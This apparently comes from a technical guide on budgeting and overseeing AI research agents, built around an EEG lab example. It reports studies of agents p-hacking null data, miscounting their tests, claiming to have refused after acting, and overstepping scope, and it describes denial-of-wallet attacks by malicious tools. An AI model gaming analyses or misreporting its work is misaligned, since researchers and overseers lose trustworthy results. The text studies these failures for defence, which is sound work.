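A warning before the cap gives the agent time to finish in an orderly way. Ye and Tan suggest issuing it when use of the most depleted resource passes 80% of its limit. If an EEG run has used 60 of its 120 calls but 2.7 million of its 3 million tokens, the host should warn the agent because token use is at 90%, even though half the calls remain.

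The warning threshold should be chosen as carefully as the cap. For the EEG batches, a warning at 80% of the 120-call cap would appear at 96 calls, exactly the number a run without problems needs. Every good run would end with a warning, and the researcher would soon ignore them. A warning at 110 calls would appear in about one run in 20. The warning should also include how much work is left. If an agent has nine calls left but needs twelve to process the last four recordings, it can't finish and should report that immediately.

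The host should reserve part of the budget for saving results. It could hold back four of the 120 calls, along with a little time, money and disk space, and release them only to the tool that writes results. It has to do this for every resource, because an agent with calls left but no permission to write more data would still lose its work. Saving each result as soon as it is ready reduces the need for this reserve. If the run then stops after 20 of the 32 recordings, a new run can start with the 21st.

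Warnings and displays depend on the agent's cooperation. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a tight token budget stated in their prompt, so the host must still refuse calls once the budget is used up.

### Inputs that waste resources

Some inputs, by accident or by design, make an agent use far more resources than its task requires. Suppose a faulty tool prints 100,000 tokens of raw EEG signal into the conversation at the tenth call, and the model rereads them at every later call. The run would exceed its cap of 3 million tokens at the 37th call, whereas a cap of 120 calls alone would have let it continue.

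Security researchers call it a denial-of-wallet attack when someone deliberately runs up an agent's costs. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) traces the risk to the link between the number of an agent's interactions and its running costs. According to *Clawdrain* (2026), *Beyond Max Tokens* also showed that a malicious tool can prolong an agent's work while the final answer stays correct. Tracking spending would therefore reveal an attack that a researcher who checks only the results would miss.

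Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in 243 runs with six families of models. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times as long as the first call's input. The costs were small, at most $3.40 per session compared with $0.025 for normal work, but they would add up over thousands of unattended sessions.

A spending cap limits the bill, but a malicious tool can still prevent the agent from finishing by exhausting the budget. The host can make this harder by shortening old tool results before it sends them to the model again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that needed earlier results completed 10 or 11 of 12 tasks, depending on the provider, when the host compressed those results, but only 2 of 12 when it deleted them.

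The team also limited the prompt's size and growth, the number of further tool calls and total spending. Together these limits contained all 41 recurring attacks in replays of recorded sessions, although a replayed attack can't adapt to the defence. Such safeguards seem rare. The team scanned 3,830 public code repositories of software that connects agents to tools, and only 71 contained a visible one.

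A spending limit can be a fixed amount, or the host can release more money as the agent makes progress. With a fixed cap of $0.10, agents completed 13 of 24 multi-step tasks. When further spending depended on progress, they completed 22, and the host interrupted none of them before the work was done. A higher fixed cap would probably have narrowed the gap, but an attacker could then have caused larger losses. Tying money to progress avoids this trade-off if software outside the agent can measure progress reliably.

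## Why should the number of analyses also be limited?

An agent can ruin a scientific result while leaving every file intact and staying within its budget. It only has to analyse the same data in different ways until one analysis gives an interesting answer, and then report that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how an opportunistic researcher tries different choices, such as which data to include, how to code the variables and which test to run, until a result is statistically significant. This practice, called p-hacking, can also happen without any intent to deceive.

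Suppose the EEG agent has finished the quality control, and the researcher asks whether people who sleep badly have different brain rhythms from people who sleep well. Suppose also that each of the 4,000 recordings comes from a different person who filled in a sleep questionnaire. The agent can compare the two groups in five frequency bands at each of four groups of electrodes, which already makes 20 comparisons.

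### False positives in 20 tests

Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups don't really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is at most 0.05, so a test of an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive 5% of the time. If sleep has no effect at all and the 20 tests are independent, the chance that every test correctly finds nothing is 0.95^20, or 36%. Therefore

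P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each must reach p ≤ 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20 × 0.0025 = 5%.

EEG comparisons aren't independent, because neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same signal. If all 20 tests were copies of one another, the chance of at least one false positive would be only 5%. For related tests, it is usually between 5% and 64%, though in theory it could reach 100% if no two tests ever gave a false positive together. Bonferroni works in all these cases, but it is stricter than necessary when the tests are closely related. A more precise method is to shuffle the sleep scores among the participants, run all 20 tests, and record the smallest p-value. After 1,000 shuffles, the lab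 knows how small the best p-value tends to be when there is no effect, given how the tests are related.

Correction also makes real effects harder to find. If a single test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, requiring p ≤ 0.0025 would lower that chance to about 41%.

### What agents do when asked for a finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two times. They asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the regression. A test fixed in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result in 98% of cases with GPT-6-Luna, 88% with GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% with Claude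 Sonnet 5.5 and 54% with Claude Opus 5.5. The rate for GPT-6-Luna was almost the same (97%) on real data from three published studies, after the team had shuffled the treatment or invented one.

The prompt put some pressure on the agents by asking for a finding. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, instead gave agents only a belief. For each of four research questions, they gave 20 agents one view and another 20 the opposite view. Every agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the effects reported by agents with opposing views was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the team shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The agents' views influenced both which models they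 tried and which one they reported.

Reviewers were unlikely to notice this from the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked, so most of the analyses looked defensible on their own. Each took only about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The evidence of selection is in the record of the other analyses the agent tried, so a lab has to keep that record.

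The effect of a stated belief may not hold for newer models. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, the effect appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found little effect even from an explicit instruction to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. Over 20 runs per group, the share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for another, with overlapping margins of error. The second agent did loosen its definition of success. In 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 without the instruction, it counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant.

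In these studies, how often agents p-hack depends on the model and the request. GPT-6-Luna ignored its assigned views on immigration but found something significant in nearly every empty dataset. The problem also occurs in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports on an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. In some sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some users had asked for this kind of help, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period was significant.

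### Why an agent can't simply correct for its own search

Many agents count their tests and apply a correction. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, for a median of 312 to 378 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding, and they put it at the start of the written report for only 7–25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

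The count is also unreliable. Bonferroni needs a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, and the list must include those the agent would have run if the data had looked different. If the EEG agent sees a promising difference at the front of the head and tests only that, it has run one test, but with other data it would have tested the back of the head instead. Gunsilius and colleagues saw this problem when they gave Sol the data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. Sol counted 26 analyses, so the correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In other runs on versions of the same data, it counted between 6 and 1,252.

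Their own remedy uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt:

1. The agent reports an analysis and its p-value.
2. A program runs that analysis on many random subsets of the data and separates the subsets where the p-value is at least as small from the rest.
3. Fresh copies of the agent analyse subsets from both groups, and the program counts how often they choose the same analysis.
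4. The program divides the rate of choosing it on favourable subsets by the overall rate, and multiplies the p-value by the result.

On the minimum-wage data, Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier of 1.72 raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials, 640 reruns per analysis cut Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. At $1.68 per run, those reruns would cost about $1,075. With 240 reruns, the method detected a moderate real effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. It also can't correct for a researcher who rewrites the prompt after seeing each answer. The method is therefore most useful when nobody limited the search beforehand.

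### Spending a fixed error allowance

To limit the search in advance, a lab can treat the 5% as a budget. This is called alpha spending, after the Greek letter for the permitted error rate. The method comes from clinical trials, where researchers want to look at the results several times before the trial ends. Test number i gets its own threshold α_i, and the thresholds must satisfy

α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ 0.05.

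Bonferroni spends the budget equally on a known number of tests. Other schedules never run out, but each new test has to meet a stricter threshold:

| Test | Equal shares for 20 tests | Half of what remains | Shares falling with 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 2nd | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0076 |
| 10th | 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
| 20th | 0.0025 | 0.00000005 | 0.00008 |
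| 21st | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With either of the last two schedules, the researcher should put the most important question first.

Software outside the agent has to run the tests and keep the account, because an agent that holds both the recordings and the sleep scores can run any test without reporting it. The lab could keep the scores on a server that accepts a proposed comparison and returns only "pass" or "fail". If the server returned p-values, the agent could see that a comparison had narrowly missed and adjust it until it passed. If the agent sees only failures, it can't use the results to choose its next comparison, so the 5% limit holds until the first pass.

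When a lab expects a search to produce many findings, it may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. Online methods do this for tests that arrive one at a time. In alpha investing, one such method, each test that finds no effect reduces the budget and each discovery adds to it, so an agent that keeps finding effects can continue testing. This works well for screening hundreds of possible EEG markers, where a few false leads are acceptable, but less well for a single headline claim, which could be one of the false findings.

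### The reusable holdout

A lab can also set aside part of its data, called a holdout, to check what the agent found in the rest. A holdout is normally reliable for only one check, because if the agent sees the result, adjusts its analysis and checks again, it gradually fits the analysis to the holdout too.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm, Thresholdout, that makes the holdout last longer. In the EEG study, the agent could get the sleep scores of 2,000 people for exploration, while a server kept the other 2,000 scores. Suppose the agent finds a rule that identifies poor sleepers correctly in 70% of the first group. It asks the server how well the rule works, and the server compares the two groups, with a little random noise in the comparison:

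| Accuracy in the agent's data | Accuracy in the holdout | Server's answer, with a threshold of 10 points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 70%, from the agent's own data | None |
| 70% | 52% | About 52%, with random noise added | One unit |

When the groups agree, the agent learns almost nothing new about the holdout. When they disagree, the rule probably fits chance features of the agent's data, so the server gives a corrected answer and counts it against the budget. The server stops after B such answers. An agent can therefore ask many questions if its rules also fit the holdout, but it soon uses up the budget if it keeps fitting noise.

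The mathematical guarantee is weak for a holdout of only 2,000 people. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a bound on the error of Thresholdout's answers of at least T/√β, where T is the threshold and β is the accepted chance of exceeding the bound. With a threshold of 10 points and β of 5%, the bound is at least about 45 points, which would be useless. Typical errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but a lab with a holdout this small shouldn't treat the algorithm as proof. Allowing a single final test would be safer.

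### Privacy budgets

Repeated questions can also disclose personal information, even if every answer is a total. Suppose an agent asks how many of the 4,000 participants take sleeping pills and learns that 613 do. If it then asks the same about everyone except participant 137 and gets 612, it knows that participant 137 takes sleeping pills.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A system M has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set S of possible answers,

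P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

With ε = 0.1, including participant 137 can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.11. For a count, this requires noise of about 10 people in either direction, which hides the difference between 613 and 612. But an agent could ask 100 times and average the noise away, so the system has to add up the ε of every answer it gives. If the lab sets a privacy budget of 1, the agent gets ten answers at 0.1 each, and the combined factor is at most e, or about 2.7.

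Thresholdout relies on the same mathematics. An answer that hardly depends on any one participant reveals little about the chance features of the sample, so an agent can't easily fit an analysis to them. Dwork and colleagues show that the algorithm's total privacy cost is at most

ε = 2B / (σn),

where n is the size of the holdout and σ sets the amount of noise. The 2 is there because each charged question costs once for the comparison and once for the answer. With 2,000 people, noise of one percentage point (σ = 0.01) and ten charged answers, ε is 1. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) stresses two properties that matter when each question depends on earlier answers: the costs add up predictably, and further processing of the answers can't increase them. The lab therefore doesn't have to predict how clever the agent will be.

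Unlike a computing budget, these budgets don't reset when a new run starts. Sub-agents, later agents and human colleagues who use the same data must all share the same budgets. A privacy budget also protects only data that stays behind the server, so it doesn't protect the raw recordings that the quality-control agent has already read.

### Brain Researcher's commitment card

Neuroimaging has so many defensible methods that no simple count of tests covers them. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a platform that makes the researcher's choices explicit before an agent analyses brain scans. In a benchmark, seven models picked the right tool first in 93.6% of tasks with the platform and 23.3% without it. The benchmark only turned the whole platform on or off, so it can't show which part helped.

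A commitment card records the researcher's decisions about the claim, its scope, the allowed alternatives and the criteria for success and failure. The software then computes a hash, a short code derived from the card's text, so anyone can later detect a change to the plan. The published example stored the hash in the project's own version history instead of with an outside timestamping service, which makes it weaker evidence of when the researcher wrote the card.

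For a longer search, the researcher also writes a contract. One example allows three cycles of analysis, using only a named family of prediction methods with covariates declared in advance. The run stops when it reaches its goal, runs out of cycles, time or computing, hits a serious problem it can't resolve, or makes no progress for a set number of cycles. A cycle may contain several analyses, such as one with and one without a particular correction, so the list of admissible analyses matters as much as the number of cycles.

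Afterwards, a claim card records which checks the result passed and gives it one of six states:

| State | Meaning | Possible EEG result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Holds in most admissible analyses, and no single defensible choice reverses it | Poor sleepers differ under nearly every method |
| Qualified | Holds only under named conditions | The difference appears only in one frequency band |
| Revised | Failed a check, but a redesigned analysis passed the same rules | The difference holds after the lab replaces a faulty sleep measure |
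| Blocked | A lack of data or a flaw in the design prevents confirmation | Only eight participants sleep badly |
| Rejected | Fails the required test | Shuffled sleep scores give equally large differences |
| Deferred | Passes internal checks but needs outside evidence | The lab is waiting for a second archive |

In one example card, the agent had 38 candidate methods for predicting behaviour from brain connections, so the platform's check corrected for the search by comparing the result with the best of all 38 on shuffled data. The claim passed, but the card limits it because the correlation fell from 0.190 to 0.105 after adjustment for demographic factors and IQ.

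A card can't prove that nobody looked at the data first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that a researcher can run a released model immediately and repeatedly, so ordinary preregistration (publishing a plan in advance) doesn't stop them from searching for a result beforehand. The same problem applies to an archive already on disk. The EEG lab could reduce it by withholding the sleep scores until someone has sealed the card.

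### The schizophrenia study

Chen and colleagues also report a study of brain connections in 181 healthy people and 182 people with schizophrenia. A collaborator brought three hypotheses, and the agent tested them with every combination of four measures of connectivity, three ways of handling confounding factors, five ways of simplifying the data, four classifiers and two levels of detail. These combinations give 480 specifications. Running many analyses like this is known as a multiverse analysis, and it isn't p-hacking, because the researchers report all the results.

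One hypothesis was that patients and healthy people differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Because of a server fault, the platform had handed the work to a general-purpose coding agent. This agent counted every result with p < 0.05 as support, even when the difference was larger within networks, the opposite of the prediction. As a result, almost all the results seemed to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer found it by reading the code, the output files and the plot of all the results.

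The corrected analysis supported the hypothesis in 12 of 24 distinct comparisons (50%). Two measures of connectivity supported it every time, and the other two never did. Only 24 of the 480 specifications tested the hypothesis in different ways, because the choice of classifier and of data simplification didn't affect the result. A Bonferroni correction for 480 tests would have been 20 times stricter than one for 24. The review marked this hypothesis as qualified, along with the other two, which had support in 18.8% and 26.0% of the relevant specifications.

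The team has since added a check that the test matches the predicted direction and a warning when a general-purpose agent takes over. In a later trial, the review accepted none of 16 invalid cases. With so few cases, the true rate of accepting invalid ones could still be as high as 19%, and the team chose the cases after it knew about this error.

The study didn't test whether a sealed commitment card stops an agent from searching selectively. The collaborator had stated the hypotheses in advance, but nobody had sealed a card, and the platform's record is an audit made afterwards. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the full sealed procedure only on a public example run by a fixed program, with no language model making choices, so the example doesn't test the card's effect on an agent either.

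### Room for exploration

These limits need to apply only to confirmatory claims, which are claims that a test supports a hypothesis. An agent can still look as widely as its computing budget allows for patterns worth testing, and report them as exploratory claims. This freedom matters because many findings begin with an unplanned look at the data, and researchers may object to limits that would prevent such discoveries. The audit in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* uses this distinction. It searches completed sessions for signs that someone looked through metrics or time periods for significance, excluded data afterwards, or extended an experiment after seeing its results.

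Two projects in Brain Researcher show why confirmation needs new data. In the first, the agent evaluated 116 methods for predicting cognitive ability from brain scans. The researcher froze one, which then reached a median correlation of 0.332, compared with 0.235 for a reconstruction of a published method (p = 0.006). But freezing the method after the search didn't make this comparison a confirmation, because it used people from the same cohort as the search and its p-value doesn't account for the search.

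The second project studied an AI model that predicts brain responses to sounds. After an open search through 15 pairs of sound categories, the researcher chose speech and tools and fixed a prediction that the model's later layers would separate them less. The prediction held in 11 of 12 comparisons on new sounds. In a final test with four new collections, the results from three agreed with the prediction, but the corrected p-value was 0.396, so Chen and colleagues reported the prediction as unsupported in that test. Further searching of the old sounds would not have revealed this result.

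For the EEG study, the lab could let the agent explore the first 2,000 people freely and then run one sealed test on the other 2,000. That test can use the full 5% significance threshold because the agent has never seen those sleep scores. If a single test on all 4,000 people would detect an effect 80% of the time, the test on 2,000 would detect it about 51% of the time. A Bonferroni correction on the full data keeps more power than this split only if the lab plans fewer than about nine tests. With a correction for 1,000 analyses, which an agent could run overnight, the chance of detecting the effect would fall to about 11%.

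## How can one tell that an agent has stopped making progress?

If an agent keeps retrying one corrupt recording, its budget will eventually end the run, but a progress test is meant to end it sooner.

### Why no test can be perfect

No general method can decide, for every program, whether it will finish, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the checker's answer. If the answer is "it will finish", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "it won't", the program stops. Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't exist. Agents write and run their own scripts, so no software can always tell a slow script from one that will never end.

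The lab doesn't need such a checker, because each batch of 32 recordings is capped at 120 tool calls and six hours. If the agent gets stuck at call 30 and a test misses it, the agent wastes at most 90 calls. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the researcher's time. Some mistakes are therefore acceptable in a practical test, provided the cap covers every loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces endless runs to feedback paths that no effective limit covers. Common toolkits include such limits, but their defaults may not suit the task. LangGraph's default is 25 steps, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). At one step per tool call, that would end an EEG batch after eight recordings.

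### Five signs of a stalled run

| Test | What it catches | Typical false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same arguments | Opening a missing file again and again | Asking whether a cluster job has finished | Small changes to the arguments each time |
| Unchanged state hash | Many steps that produce no files | Reading documentation before starting | A log file that keeps growing |
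| No newly validated output | Rewriting results that were already finished | Several difficult recordings in a row | Wrong results that pass the check |
| Flat score over k steps | Tuning that no longer helps | A plateau before an improvement | Gains that are only noise |
| A step far slower than earlier ones | A program that hangs | A busy file system | A fast loop |

Repeated calls are the easiest sign to detect. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a host that computes a fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. This catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added it because they saw agents repeatedly read a non-existent file, and their existing limits reacted much later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter formula that flags a single repeat within the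 window. That would cause many false alarms, since an agent has good reason to reread a file it has just changed.

*DeLoop* (2026) avoids those alarms by counting a repeat only if the call and its result have both occurred before. Waiting for a cluster job can still cause a false alarm, because the scheduler may return "running" for three hours. The host should do the waiting instead and wake the agent when the job ends. Repeats can also go undetected if the results contain the current time, so the host has to remove such details before comparing.

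Sometimes a message is enough to end a loop. *RADAgent* (2026) runs genomics pipelines with an open model that tends to repeat a tool call when it should finish. The host detects this and makes the model write a summary. It did this 14 times in six sessions, and the loop ended in 12 of those cases. In the other two, the agent reached its cap on calls.

A state hash is a hash of, say, the output folder, so it changes whenever a file does. If it stays the same for many steps, the agent is producing nothing. The host should also compare it with older values, because an agent that repeatedly makes and undoes the same change alters the hash at every step but only alternates between two values.

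The flat-score test suits tasks with a measurable result. Suppose the agent is tuning a detector of dead electrodes against 50 hand-labelled recordings, and each step has a 20% chance of improving the score. The chance of five steps in a row without improvement is 0.8^5, or 33%, so a test with k = 5 would often stop useful work. With k = 20 the chance is about 1%, but the agent can waste 20 steps before anyone notices.

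For the slow-step test, the host compares each call with earlier calls in the same run, for example by flagging any call that takes ten times the median time. PegasusAI Studio has such a warning. If one normal call in 1,000 is that slow, the 12,000 calls for the whole archive would produce about 12 false alarms, which is tolerable for a warning but not for an automatic stop.

An agent can look busy on most of these measures while failing. It might try a different program on the corrupt file each time, save notes on every attempt and report that it is close to a solution. The calls differ, the folder changes and no step is slow. OpenHands, a coding agent, detects stagnation by looking for five fixed patterns. *The cognitive companion* makes the related objection that such rules can't recognise an agent that keeps repeating the same idea in new words. Counting validated output avoids this problem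 because it measures only what the agent has finished.

### A combined test for one EEG batch

The agent normally needs three calls per recording. With illustrative thresholds, the host could run:

```
after each tool call:
    if another recording has passed the check:  idle = 0
    otherwise:                                  idle = idle + 1

    if all 32 recordings have passed:           finish
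    if idle = 12:                               suspend the run
    if the same call gave the same result
       3 times in the last 20 calls,
       or the output folder is unchanged
       for 6 calls:                             tell the agent, once per stall

during each tool call:
    if it has taken 10 times the median:        warn the researcher
```

The last rule needs a separate timer, because a call that hangs prevents the algorithm from checking the rules above it. The algorithm has no separate test for a flat score, because the number of recordings that have passed already serves as the score.

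A program that the agent can't modify has to check the agent's progress. It confirms that each result belongs to the right recording, covers every electrode and agrees with a fixed detector about which electrodes recorded no signal. It accepts "unreadable" as a result only if it can't open the file either. Each recording counts once, so rewriting an old result doesn't count as progress.

Suppose the agent finishes 19 recordings in 57 calls and the 20th is corrupt. If it tries to open the file the same way three times, the host tells it at call 60 to record the file as unreadable and move on. If it varies its attempts, the repeated-call test may miss them, but the host suspends the run at call 69, which saves up to 51 calls.

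The threshold of 12 calls should come from supervised runs. If 2% of recordings legitimately need more than 12, about 48% of batches would contain at least one and stop unnecessarily. If only 0.1% need more, 3% of batches would stop this way. The check also doesn't test whether the agent judged movement correctly. An agent that called every recording usable could make perfect progress by this measure, so the researcher still has to review a sample.

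### When is another step worth its cost?

These tests detect a stall after it has happened. A more general rule is to continue only while the expected gain from another step exceeds its cost:

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that the step succeeds, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the step.

Suppose a recovered recording is worth $2 to the lab and each repair attempt costs $0.10. Half of all corrupt files are repairable, and on those each attempt works 30% of the time. The first attempt then has a 15% chance of success. Every failure makes it more likely that the file is beyond repair:

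| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt works | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | $0.30 | Continue |
| 1 | 12.4% | $0.25 | Continue |
| 2 | 9.9% | $0.20 | Continue |
| 3 | 7.7% | $0.15 | Continue |
| 4 | 5.8% | $0.12 | Continue |
| 5 | 4.3% | $0.09 | Stop |

The rule considers only the next step, which works here because the chances keep falling. It would fail if the agent first had to read a manual, since reading alone repairs nothing. The lab would then have to compare the combined cost of reading and repairing with the combined gain.

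The right number of attempts also depends heavily on the share of corrupt files that are repairable, which the lab probably doesn't know, since few labs have enough corrupt files to estimate it. The agent should make up to 11 attempts if 90% are repairable, but none if only 10% are. Failed attempts, like the agent's other errors, are also unlikely to be independent.

Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed doesn't solve the problem. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at every turn how much more budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In every combination of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that later failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Their predictions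 of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

These late warnings still had some use. Ending a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A lab could accept that loss for tasks it can easily repeat, but perhaps not for the only repair attempt on an irreplaceable recording.

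### Agents that recognise useless results and keep searching

An agent may judge its situation correctly and still not act on that judgement. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using a search tool that they could make fail. Each question required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs, and the agent had eight actions to search and answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. In some runs the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up immediately would also have been a mistake.

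After each result, the team made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the agent there whether the result was useful. The agents whose judgements were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. The table shows how often agents answered without help after five useless results in a row. It also shows the share of correct answers with and without an enforced stopping rule, averaged over six patterns of failure.

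| Model | Parameters | Answered after five useless results | Correct, no help | Correct, enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 3 of 122 | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not public | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | 59.8% |
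| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not public | Not recorded | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Most of the detailed experiments used the three smallest models. The larger ones were tested less, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered only 100 questions, too few to show that its gain was real. It was the only model that, without help, based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have intervened.

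The agents could often have answered the questions despite getting useless results. When the host forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five such results, it got 114 of 284 questions right, presumably from memory.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what makes an agent stop. Useless results accumulate as the deadline approaches, so an agent that responds only to the deadline can seem to respond to evidence. The team therefore compared decisions at the same step between a group in which every result so far had been useless and a group in which an earlier result had been useful. An agent that keeps track of useless results should answer more often in the first group. Without help, all four open models answered less often in that group, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

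Telling the agents about the eight-action budget made the smaller models answer, but mostly with their last action. With the budget doubled to 16, these models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, made roughly twice as many tool calls on a failing source, and got no more answers right. Qwen3-32B answered only one step later, but still made 46% more calls without any gain.

Under the enforced rule, the host removed the search tools after five consecutive results were judged useless, so the agents could only answer. Doubling the budget no longer changed when they answered. The same rule written into the prompt worked only partly, and showing agents a running count of their useless results didn't make them use it to decide when to stop. Stating a price for each call didn't help the smaller models either, even though it gave them what they needed to apply the value rule.

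Stating the budget increased correct answers about as much as the enforced rule did for two of the small models, and more for Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to answer too early. Combining the two worked at least as well as either alone. Part of the rule's benefit came just from making agents answer at some point. A control that stopped them after random signals recovered more than half of the gain for two of the three small models it was tested on, and about a fifth for the third.

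A limit of five failures suits tools that recover after at most three. When the team made the tool recover after exactly five, the limit lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points because it ended the search just before the tool worked again. An EEG lab would also have to change what happens after the stop, because a model's training may supply the answer to a general-knowledge question but not whether recording 0137 is usable. Once the host removes the repair tools, the agent should only be able to report the file as unresolved.

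### How well do agents know when not to act?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline.

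Many failures resembled those in the search experiment. When the problem became visible only during the work, 74% of the agents that wrongly went ahead had already seen it in a tool's output. Agents were no more careful with tasks that changed data than with tasks that only asked for a report. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have declined, agents acted and then claimed to have refused, so researchers can't rely on an agent's closing message.

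In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used. They told nine models to judge first whether each task was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent lowered the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. A human check of a sample found that about 6% of the tasks were solvable, so continuing wasn't always wrong.

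Each of the 889 questions in *HopRefusalBench* (2026) contains a step that nobody can answer. The benchmark distinguishes between agents that stop for the right reason, stop too early, give a wrong reason or use up their searches without answering, whereas other tests combine these outcomes. The distinction matters for the EEG agent too, because a corrupt file and running out of calls both leave a recording without a verdict but require different responses from the lab.

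### Why stopping and out-of-scope actions belong in one measurement

An agent that can't finish and doesn't stop has more chances to do something it shouldn't. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats each attempt as having four possible outcomes. The agent completes the task, stops safely, causes an effect outside its permitted scope, or continues to the next attempt. If s, g and e are the chances of the first three at each attempt, and h is their sum, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

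(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

Take an impossible task, so that s = 0, and let e be 1% per attempt:

| Chance of a safe stop per attempt | Out-of-scope effect within 20 attempts | Within 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 70% |
| 9% | 9% | 10% |

Both agents are equally likely to overstep on each attempt. A benchmark that counts only oversteps would give them very different scores without showing why, and one that counts only stops would not measure the harm. The formula assumes that the chances stay constant, which is doubtful for an agent that takes more or fewer risks as its budget runs down. Bouke also divides e into the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Permissions mainly reduce the second, so they help even if the agent never learns to stop.

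Few evaluations provide the numbers that this calculation needs. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. Running out of budget counted as an ordinary failure in 79. One person did most of the classification, and a second reader agreed only moderately on some questions, so the exact counts are uncertain.

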